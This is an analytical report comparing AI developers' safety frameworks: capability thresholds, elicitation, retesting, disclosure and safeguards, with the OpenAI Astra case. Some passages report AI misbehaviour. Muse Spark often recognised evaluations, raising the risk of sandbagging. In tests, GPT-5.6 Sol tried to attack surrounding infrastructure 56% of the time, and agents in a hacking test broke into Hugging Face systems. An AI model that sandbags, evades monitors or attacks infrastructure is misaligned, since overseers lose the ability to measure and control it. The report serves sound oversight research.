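Anthropic has a comparable threshold but requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. In version 3.4, one way for a model to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they otherwise would have in two. Anthropic's example uses "effective scaleup", which is growth in computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scaleup is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

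Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

Despite this detail, Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the case where overall progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI doing much of the research. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. A stricter developer could reasonably have decided the opposite while keeping the same number, two, so the precision of the threshold depends heavily on what Anthropic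 chooses to compare.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI (2025) went further than most developers in using numbers. Its framework of August 2025 contains two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry, and it must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Both are easy to understand, and neither is a capability threshold.

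#### Restricted queries

For the first condition, xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal set of harmless and restricted questions. The answer rate is how often a model answers questions it should refuse, so it measures a safeguard. A model that could design a new pathogen would pass if it nearly always refused to do so, and it would still have that ability if someone stole its weights or bypassed the refusals.

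As a test of refusals, the condition is still rather loose. A model that answers 4% of restricted queries passes. If each question independently had that chance of being answered, someone who asked twenty would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. A model could also pass while answering far more than 4% of the questions on one topic. xAI tries to block help with five critical steps towards a weapon, including acquiring materials and carrying out laboratory methods. If the test had twenty questions on each step, a model could answer four of the twenty on laboratory methods, refuse everything else, and still pass.

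xAI does not specify whether the limit applies when users are actively trying to defeat the refusals. This is a serious omission, because a user who finds one trick that works can keep using it.

Meta gives a similar figure in version 2 of its framework, as an example of what it would require of a model that had reached the framework's "high" level. On a test called BioTIER, the model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Comparing Meta's 80% with xAI's implied 95% means little because the questions are different. Meta does at least include attacks, and it ties the figure to a capability threshold.

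#### The dishonesty rate

MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and has to tell a potential visitor whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model, without a role, whether there are mammoths at the zoo. If the answers conflict, MASK counts the first one as a lie.

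xAI uses this result as its condition for the risk of losing control of a model. The connection is weak. Critics of the framework pointed out that a model which exaggerates because its instructions push it to do so is not pursuing aims of its own. A model that did have hidden aims might recognise the test and answer honestly in order to pass. Nor does honesty limit what a model can do, since a perfectly truthful model could still be an excellent hacker. And even if MASK measured the right thing, a limit of one lie in every two answers would be hard to defend. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model could stay below the limit without being honest very often.

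#### What can be said for xAI

xAI has a fair reply on biology and chemistry. A capability threshold lets a developer put off expensive safeguards until a model is dangerous enough to need them. xAI uses filters to block detailed help with the five critical steps anyway, so for ordinary misuse it matters less whether a particular model has crossed a line. This reply does not cover theft of the weights, or a future model that needs much stronger protection than the current filters provide.

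xAI is also open about the difficulty of testing for loss of control. It acknowledges that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. It presents the two conditions as a start, and plans to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

xAI's framework lists four suitable benchmarks for dangerous knowledge or skill, including one on practical virology and one on hacking, but xAI set no score on any of them at which it would have to act. For cyberattacks, xAI relies on its basic refusal policy because, it says, outside testers found its models less able than a human professional. That comparison would make a good qualitative threshold, and xAI could have written it down as a commitment.

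The strongest argument for numerical thresholds is that they made a breach easy for anyone to see. About a week after publishing its framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in its model card, above the framework's limit of 50%.

xAI argued in the model card that the release was low-risk because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was unlikely to see wide use as a general assistant. It may well have been right. But this defence rested mainly on what the model could do, which neither of xAI's conditions measures.

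### The case for thresholds in words

Most developers avoid numbers deliberately, and they have two main reasons: tests go out of date, and someone has to interpret the results.

Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests in October 2024. It argued that such tests can miss new risks or lead to more caution than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Meta also has no fixed set of tests that it applies to every model. It bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes because it expects those to change less than the capabilities of any particular model.

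OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It argues that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not prove a model has it. A model may answer virology questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence such as expert testing and third-party studies before making what it calls a "holistic judgment".

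These are good reasons against building a threshold on a single benchmark, as Magic did with its coding tests, but much weaker reasons for not specifying how much help a model must give to cross it. A developer could keep a fixed limit, such as a doubling of novices' success rate, and change the tasks whenever better ones appeared. OpenAI's research-speed threshold does not depend on any particular test either.

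Nor is it hard to update a published test. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so it could have replaced an outdated test within weeks, perhaps in an appendix that did not need the board's approval. (Frequent revision has its own danger, since a developer can loosen a threshold as easily as it can update a test.)

#### When a threshold in words was crossed

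The argument about judgement is stronger, and there is now a case that counts against the worry that developers will always judge in their own favour. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is defined entirely in words. A model crosses it if, for example, it can use suitable tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the decision meant that it needed stronger safeguards.

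So a company can reach an inconvenient conclusion even when its threshold has no numbers. This threshold probably helped by describing an observable feat, which OpenAI could check more easily than "meaningful" assistance to a novice. OpenAI has also followed a useful rule of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

Still, one case is weak evidence, and an outsider with the same test results could not have confidently predicted the decision. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

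Thresholds described in words also work better when there are several, because a developer then has to report progress before the danger is acute. Microsoft has four levels. OpenAI had four in its first framework but dropped "Low" and "Medium" in version 2. A critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels were worth keeping, even if they triggered no action, because they provided a scale for comparing models.

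The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly restores such a scale, with three tiers for CBRN weapons. OpenAI writes that this system "quantifies" capabilities. The company sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but its descriptions of the tiers do not include those scores or any other quantities.

#### Using a number as an alarm

A developer can combine a number with judgement by publishing a score that triggers closer examination and leaving the final decision to people who can weigh all the evidence.

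Meta sets a numerical threshold for cyberattack capability in version 2 of its framework. It first gives a model simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and completes harder tests before deploying it.

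The harder tests also have fairly concrete pass marks, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarms, or producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

This arrangement largely answers the objection that tests become outdated as models improve. Once every new model scores above 75%, the simple challenges no longer distinguish between models, but Meta then has to run the harder tests every time. An outdated threshold therefore creates some extra work for Meta but does not let a dangerous model through. On this point Meta, a late adopter, has published a more concrete procedure than OpenAI, which has preset scores but leaves them out of its framework.

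Meta has no equivalent score for biological and chemical weapons, probably because a computer can run a hacking test safely and check the result, while no one can safely ask volunteers to build a weapon and see whether it works. Meta also withholds some details of its threat scenarios for security reasons, which is sensible if those details would help an attacker. It could still publish a score on a safer substitute, such as troubleshooting harmless laboratory procedures, and commit to investigating further if a model reaches it, though the score's usefulness would depend on the quality of the testing.

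## Commitments to bring out a model's full ability in testing

A model's test score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of weapons-planning tasks. Its testers first type in the tasks as plain prompts, and the model completes 22%. They then connect it to a search engine and laboratory software, and it completes 38%. Finally, they fine-tune it by training it a little further on similar tasks, and it completes 57%.

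Only the last test shows that the model can cross the threshold. A developer that stopped at plain prompts could truthfully report a score below half the limit. Weak elicitation can even cancel out a strict threshold. A developer with a 30% limit that used only plain prompts would release this model without extra safeguards, while one with a 50% limit that used fine-tuning would not do so.

The score that should count depends on who might misuse the model. Nearly anyone can write a prompt, and a user with some programming skill can add tools. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a service that lets customers train it. The 57% score therefore matters if the developer publishes the weights, sells such a service or has the weights stolen. Otherwise, 38% may be the fairer figure.

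Refusals can also hide what a model knows, because it gets no credit for a question it declines to answer. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Without such a version, refusals can leave gaps in the results. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) compared its Muse Spark model with three rivals but left out Claude Opus 4.6's results in chemistry and biology, because that model refused so many of the questions.

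Even the number of attempts makes a big difference to a model's measured success rate. Meta's warning threshold for hacking ability is a 75% success rate with ten attempts per challenge. A model with a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would solve about 75% of them within ten if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), so a report could give its success rate as either 13% or 75%.

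### A ladder of commitments

A framework at the lowest level of specificity doesn't mention elicitation. At the next level, the developer states a general intention to test thoroughly. A more specific framework names techniques, which lets an outsider check whether the developer used them, and matches those techniques to the resources of a realistic attacker, which gives some idea of how much effort is enough. At the highest level, the developer also promises to publish the effort and cost.

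The table classifies each framework by its own wording. Meta's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, and the rest comes from the excerpts that METR collected in December 2025. The scores come from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed how well each framework justifies the claim that its elicitation would match attackers' efforts.

| Rung | Developer | What it commits to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
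| Published effort and cost | Meta, version 2 | Reports with details of elicitation, time and resources | 50% (earlier version) |
| Matched to a realistic attacker | OpenAI | Approximating what the attacker in its threat model could extract | 90% |
| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers | 75% |
| | Microsoft | Resources extrapolated to those of attackers | 75% |
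| Named techniques | G42 | Prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools | 50% |
| | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | 50% |
| General intention | Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations" | 25% |
| No mention | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | – | 0% |

Amazon's commitment sounds the most demanding because its "maximal capability evaluations" are meant to determine the "outer bounds" of what a model can do. But Amazon names no techniques in this passage, so a team could claim to have kept the commitment whether it tried a few clever prompts or spent three months on fine-tuning. A test also can't establish an outer bound, since someone may find a better method soon afterward.

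OpenAI's wording is more modest and more useful. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, so in the invented example it would have to read 38% as "at least 38%". It also commits to testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that helps it plan, use tools and work through long tasks). But the passage doesn't include a safety margin, so if the threshold is 50%, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would find "at least 38%" reassuring.

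Microsoft names several techniques, including fine-tuning the model on the capability under test, and says the resources spent on elicitation should be "extrapolated out" to those of the attackers it has in mind. This guards against both underestimating and overestimating what those attackers could do with the model. A few employees with two weeks may miss something that a determined group would find in a year. But if a developer puts its best engineers and a huge amount of computing power into one test, it may find an ability that no small group could reach, and then restrict a fairly harmless model.

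Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, took much the same approach. It also told testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks (tricks that get around refusals). Stelling and colleagues note that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic gives quantitative specifics. The OpenAI passage METR quotes has no figures for attackers' time or money either, so OpenAI's higher score probably reflects a fuller list of methods.

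Google DeepMind only just reaches the third level. It "seeks" to give models appropriate scaffolding, the only technique named in the passage. G42 has the same score but lists three techniques, and adds that it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This is a sensible precaution, because testing them in English could underestimate their abilities.

The safety-adjacent developers average 72% on this criterion and the late adopters 22%, a much wider gap than in the overall scores. However, five of the late adopters score zero, and the other four average 50%, the same as Google DeepMind's score.

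Lack of money is a better excuse for leaving out these commitments than for setting vague thresholds. Thorough elicitation takes skilled engineers and computing power, and a small company may not want to promise what it cannot afford. It could still promise something cheaper, such as testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests and listing the tools it used. Nvidia and xAI, two of the five developers that scored zero, also have plenty of computing power.

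### The EU Code's clause and Meta's promise

An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. They must minimise the risk that tests fail to bring out a model's full ability and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The Code lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and extra computing power during the test as examples of suitable techniques. According to the Future of Life Institute, the methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. These requirements put the Code on the fourth rung.

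The Code therefore requires more of some signatories than their own frameworks do. Amazon has to go beyond the general intention in its framework, and xAI, which signed this chapter, has a duty that its framework of August 2025 does not mention. The "state of the art" changes as testing methods improve, which keeps the clause from going out of date. But to enforce it, the AI Office has to know both what the best testers can do and what a particular developer did.

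The clause does not cover every test. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, and these need not meet the appendix's standard. That is reasonable if the lighter tests serve as a warning, but they may never give one if they use plain prompts and the model scores 22%.

Meta declined to sign the Code, yet its public promise is more specific in one respect. In version 2 of its framework, Meta commits to publishing a preparedness report with each major release, describing how it elicited the model's abilities, how much time and resources it spent, and what access it gave to evaluators. A score of 38% is weak evidence that a model is safe after two days of work, but fairly strong evidence after three months. If readers knew how much time and resources Meta had spent, they could judge whether an attacker had the resources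 to try harder. Meta may redact trade secrets, which could conceivably include costs, but it promises to explain its redactions where it can.

Meta is less firm about its methods, which "may include" fine-tuning and helpful-only versions. But if it might release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it commits to training that model on the relevant subject to estimate the upper limit of its ability.

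When a model works through a long task by itself, Meta's testers will also let it keep generating text until it reaches its maximum length or its performance levels off. This rule is useful because a score that is still rising when testers stop partly reflects their budget. The testers will also read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix, such as a model giving up because a tool was badly set up.

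### How often developers retest

If a test result is only a lower bound, it also goes out of date as tools improve. The model in the invented example might score 38% with this year's tools and 52% with next year's, even if its developer changes nothing. A developer that tests only before release would miss this increase.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. A model could meet that condition through either a fourfold increase in computing power and efficiency combined or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no more precise way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues gave this rule a score of 100% because it was the only one that used both fixed intervals and computing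 power.

Naver came second with 90%. It aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, which is more frequent than Anthropic's schedule. But Naver commits only to testing often, and does not specify how hard it will try to bring out a model's full ability or which results it would consider concerning.

Microsoft scored 75%. It runs a first round of tests at least every six months to pick up improvements from fine-tuning and tools. G42 and Magic scored 50%, and the other seven developers scored 10% or less.

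Those seven include OpenAI, with 0%, and Google DeepMind, with 10%. Despite these low scores, both companies say when they will test. OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address, including new frontier models, major new features, and updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Amazon, which also scored 0%, retests before major updates.

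All these triggers are changes that the developer makes, so they may not prompt retesting when a model stays the same but its users get better at using it. OpenAI sets no date for retesting, which is odd because it treats its results as a lower bound on the grounds that elicitation keeps improving.

The two groups are close on this criterion. The safety-adjacent developers average 37% and the late adopters 29%, but without Anthropic the first group would average 5%. A retesting schedule is easy to write down, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't adopt one.

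The Code has since partly filled this gap. Signatories must update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months while the model is on the market, and must repeat the full risk assessment each time. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have signed, so they now have a deadline even if their own frameworks don't set one.

### What recent model reports disclose

A developer may do much less or much more elicitation than it has promised. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index includes an indicator for how clearly companies explain their elicitation. The Institute listed what each company had disclosed about its flagship model but did not grade the indicator separately. It graded risk assessment as a whole, which covers this indicator and five others, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-.

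| Model | Extra attempts or thinking time | Tools and scaffolding | Versions with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | For weapons and AI research |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | For outside researchers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes, in the report on an earlier model | Not listed |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | For chemistry, biology and social engineering |
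| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not listed | Not listed | For dual-use abilities |

The index found no disclosure from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, the four companies that then had no framework. This doesn't prove that frameworks increase disclosure, since a company that takes testing seriously is more likely both to have a framework and to disclose.

xAI did slightly more than it promised, since it tested Grok 4.1 with safeguards removed. This is probably the most important single step for a model trained to refuse dangerous questions. Still, the index lists no tools or extra attempts for Grok 4.1, so its scores may be closer to the 22% in the invented example than to the 38%.

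OpenAI's practice mostly matches its wording. It gave GPT-5.5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and a computer with attack software already installed. It also described its tests of AI research ability as a lower bound. In its framework, OpenAI promises to use a version with negligible refusals in its own capability tests. The index's elicitation indicator mentions such versions only for outside researchers, but another part of the index lists one among the versions used in the cybersecurity tests, so the summary may just be incomplete.

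Google DeepMind's results show why it helps to test more than one setting. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in all its risk areas with Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. In cybersecurity, the model did significantly worse in that mode than without it, so testing only with Deep Think would have underestimated its ability. Google DeepMind tested both ways, and the model reached the early-warning level but not the threshold itself.

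Anthropic did less to bring out Claude Opus 4.7's full ability in tests where its policy did not require a decision. It used extended thinking in most of its weapons tests. In the cybersecurity tests, it turned extended thinking off and left the effort setting at its default, although the model did have a separate tool for thinking between steps. Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cybersecurity, so a low score had no consequences, but the public still reads it as a measure of what the model can do.

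#### Meta's first report under its new promise

Meta published the Muse Spark report in the same month as version 2 of its framework, so the report is an early check on the new promise. Meta describes its methods in fair detail. It used a single system prompt optimised to bring out general ability, and adjusted the tools and scaffolding for longer tasks. The Institute's summary adds that Meta allowed up to 30 attempts at some hacking challenges. It also lists hardware but gives no figures for staff time or money.

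Meta ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and the Institute records the results as a lower-bound estimate. Keeping a model from searching the internet for help with a nerve agent is understandable, but an attacker would have internet access. The low estimate did little harm in this case because Meta rated the model "high" risk anyway and added safeguards.

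The report also shows how hard it is to meet the Code's second aim, preventing deception by the model. Apollo Research, which tests for such behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. In Meta's own tests, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found little sign of sandbagging on its dangerous-capability tests, but conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible. Giving the model more tools or attempts would not prevent this.

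#### Two tests missing from the reports

None of the five developers in the table lists fine-tuning a model to make it better at dangerous tasks. They have published various versions of the 38% in the invented example, but not the 57%. Meta says it left out this fine-tuning because it assumes a user without access to the weights. That assumption is fair for ordinary customers, but it is harder to reconcile with Meta's framework, under which the assessment of "critical" chemical and biological risk covers scenarios where someone steals the weights and could therefore fine-tune the model.

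Human trials, the most direct way to measure how much a model helps a novice, are also missing. Anthropic ran trials with both novices and experts for some earlier models, but the Future of Life Institute found none in the report on Claude Opus 4.7, and none for the current flagship models of the other eight companies. These trials are slow and expensive, so developers may reasonably skip them for a minor update. But if they skip them for several updates in a row, small improvements could add up without being measured in a trial.

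The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's reports would be especially informative, because it is one of the few developers that clearly commit in their frameworks to fine-tuning on the ability under test. According to METR's excerpts, both companies commit to publishing information about their evaluations, but neither commits to describing its elicitation. Either could therefore meet that commitment by publishing a reassuring score without reporting how hard its testers tried to bring out the model's full ability.

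## How safeguards are tied to thresholds

Some frameworks are much more precise than others about how the developer must respond when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Some developers simply list their safeguards, such as encrypting model weights, filtering harmful requests and monitoring accounts. Others assign safeguards to a threshold, for example by promising to filter requests once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A few also state a standard that the safeguards must meet, such as blocking 99 out of 100 attempts to get such help.

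A list of safeguards covers what the developer does today, but not what it will add when its models become more dangerous. Assigning safeguards to thresholds specifies those additions, but a developer could comply with a filter that hardly works. Setting a standard that the safeguards must meet leaves the developer free to choose its methods and gives outsiders something to judge the result by. The developer then needs a way to prove it has met the standard, and a rule for what it will do if it hasn't.

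### G42's four levels

G42 has most of this chain, starting with its threshold for models that could help a beginner develop a biological weapon. In the excerpts that METR collected, G42 promises "strict, proactive measures" for such models. That phrase is vague, but G42's four levels make the promise more concrete. Stelling and colleagues found detailed safeguards against misuse at levels 1, 2 and 3, but not at level 4. G42 also ties its security measures to levels.

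G42 also sets a standard for security. At one level, it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious individual or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model's weights. G42 doesn't put a number on "highly unlikely", but it names the kinds of attacker, so a security specialist could work out roughly what defence is needed. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for its security standards, the highest score of the twelve developers.

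G42's framework is much weaker on showing that its security is adequate and on committing to halt. G42 scored no more than 10% for showing that its security would meet the standard. METR credits it with conditions for halting both release and development, but Stelling and colleagues gave it at most 25% for how clear and binding its commitment to halt is. A reader can therefore predict fairly well how G42 plans to protect a level 3 model, but would struggle to tell afterwards whether the protection was good enough.

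### OpenAI's chain and the Astra case

A model has since reached the end of OpenAI's chain from thresholds to requirements, so this section covers that chain in more detail. Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework assigns requirements to each threshold as follows.

| Area | At "High" | At "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |
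| Cybersecurity | The same, plus High-standard safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | High-standard security | The same |

The assignments differ because they address different dangers. A model that is good at hacking could cause harm inside OpenAI even without a malicious user, for instance by getting around the company's monitoring, so internal use needs safeguards too.

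For misuse, OpenAI sets three targets at the High level: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use through monitoring, and restricting some access to vetted users. It also lists ways to test whether the safeguards work but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, does not commit to using them.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework states what happens when a model reaches the Critical level, but it doesn't set a standard that the safeguards must meet. Requiring safeguards to be "specified" is also rather weak, because a developer can specify a safeguard long before it works. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which closes this loophole if OpenAI interprets "sufficiently" strictly.

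OpenAI had to apply this wording in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Other work on Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

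OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls. The company isolated software that runs code written by the model and cut riskier work off from the internet. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

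OpenAI also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, but that pause followed a separate incident in which agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

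One could argue that OpenAI kept its promise, since on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical and it announced tighter controls the same day. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development until it had a Critical standard. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards at this level must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on well-protected systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But it announced in the same post that Astra had passed, so outsiders had little chance to examine the standard before OpenAI applied it.

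The evidence in the post is good but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring were left to catch the remaining 8.5%. In tests that tempted the model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI gives no pass mark for these tests, so a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

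OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

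### Security for model weights

Amazon describes its security in more detail than any other developer, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for this. The description fills nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. Amazon also uses formal methods (mathematical checks that a system behaves as designed) to verify some of its measures, which earned it the highest score for proof, 50%. Much of this was probably easy to write, because Amazon sells secure cloud computing and could describe systems it already had.

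Amazon promises only "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses a threshold, so a reader cannot tell which extra protections it would get. Microsoft describes less (49%) but ties specific measures to capability levels for high-risk models, so a reader can better predict what Microsoft will do.

Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Both described their measures in detail for one level but only vaguely for the next. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had detailed controls in six areas for its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard but only broad outcomes for the stricter ASL-3. OpenAI gave details for High models but not for Critical ones. xAI and Naver scored 0%. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which was enough for METR to count model security among the subjects xAI covers.

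The ranking changes completely when Stelling and colleagues score companies on stating what their security must achieve. G42 came first, followed by Google DeepMind and Meta at 75%. OpenAI came last with 10% because it did not state what would count as sufficient. Meta's results are roughly the reverse of Amazon's, since it scored only 10% for describing its measures. For its critical level, Meta promised that access would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts", which an auditor could check without knowing anything about the encryption.

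Google DeepMind takes its security standards from RAND, which defines five levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations. An outside specialist can test a company's security against such a scale, and two companies at the same level should have comparable protection.

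Google DeepMind also gives reasons for matching a RAND level to a capability threshold. One is that someone who stole a sufficiently advanced model could use it to build still more powerful ones. This reasoning earned Google DeepMind 50% for quantitative security standards, on which ten of the twelve developers scored zero. But Google DeepMind concludes that stronger security "is therefore recommended", which is not quite a promise to provide it.

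Version 2 of Meta's framework has a similar weakness. Meta promises tighter access controls for "high" models to prevent theft or tampering, but for the more dangerous "critical" models it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technical qualification is reasonable, since nobody can guarantee perfect security. The commercial one is harder to defend, because it lets Meta give up protection on grounds of cost at the level where a theft would do the most harm.

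### Protection against misuse

Stelling and colleagues scored the early adopters higher on misuse safeguards, giving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 40% each and every late adopter between 10% and 30%. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere all list measures such as refusals and output monitoring without specifying which ones apply at which capability level. The contrast with security may arise because large technology companies have protected data for decades, whereas protecting a chatbot from jailbreaks is a new problem on which the early adopters had more practice.

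OpenAI scored highest on stated standards, with 75% for its three targets, while Anthropic scored 50%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help from any generally accessible system. This standard covers both the attacker and the outcome, but Anthropic had no standard for the level above.

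Meta scored 10% because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate" without defining the word. That score is probably out of date. In version 2, Meta describes a moderate model as one that could not substantially contribute to any of its threat scenarios, so safeguards must bring a dangerous model back below the threshold. Meta also assumes that attackers will try jailbreaks through the normal interface if the weights are private, and that they can also retrain the model if the weights are published. Published weights need much stronger safeguards because an attacker may be able to train the model to stop refusing.

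Stelling and colleagues scored no developer above 10% for a measurable standard. This is a little harsh on xAI, whose limit on answers to restricted queries is measurable, though loose. They may have discounted it because xAI does not tie it to a capability level. They could not have counted Meta's figures for safe responses, which are newer than the text they scored. xAI and Meta, the two developers with published figures for refusals, are both late adopters.

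Anthropic now uses a relative standard. In version 3.4 of its framework, it promises that its filters against chemical and biological misuse will be "at least as robust" as the first ones it deployed. This should keep the filters from getting weaker, and someone with access to both sets could test whether they have. But filters that were good enough for the first model may not be good enough for a much more capable one, or against attackers who have had years to practise.

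Safeguards against loss of control are further behind. The median score was 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was only 30%. OpenAI's framework describes properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out dangerous tasks by itself, but Stelling and colleagues regard these as goals rather than measurable standards.

### What happens when the safeguards are not good enough

The table shows what each developer promises to do if a model reaches a threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. The wording for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic comes from their own documents, and the wording for xAI comes from Stelling and colleagues. The entries for the other eight are based on METR's December 2025 classification.

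| Developer and version | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "Do not deploy" | "Halt further development" at the Critical level |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | "Proceed […] only if" safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | "Proceed […] only if" risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | "Will delay" in two scenarios, otherwise "would strongly consider pausing" | The same |
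| xAI (August 2025) | "May temporarily fully shut down" the system | No condition |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, G42, Microsoft | Condition for stopping | Condition for stopping |
| Amazon, Naver | Condition for stopping | No condition |
| Magic, Nvidia | No condition | Condition for stopping |
| Cohere | No condition | No condition |

OpenAI's framework uses the most direct verbs, but Stelling and colleagues note that it does not address withdrawing a model already in use. A withdrawal clause matters because a developer may discover a model's dangerous ability, or a way around its safeguards, only after release.

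Meta's "only if" is effectively a promise to stop otherwise, although its earlier "we will stop development" was plainer. The phrase "acceptable levels" is open to wide interpretation. In a later passage, Meta sets a stricter condition and will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. As a practical reason for stopping, it says that securing such a model would mean restricting access to very few people, while active development requires a larger team.

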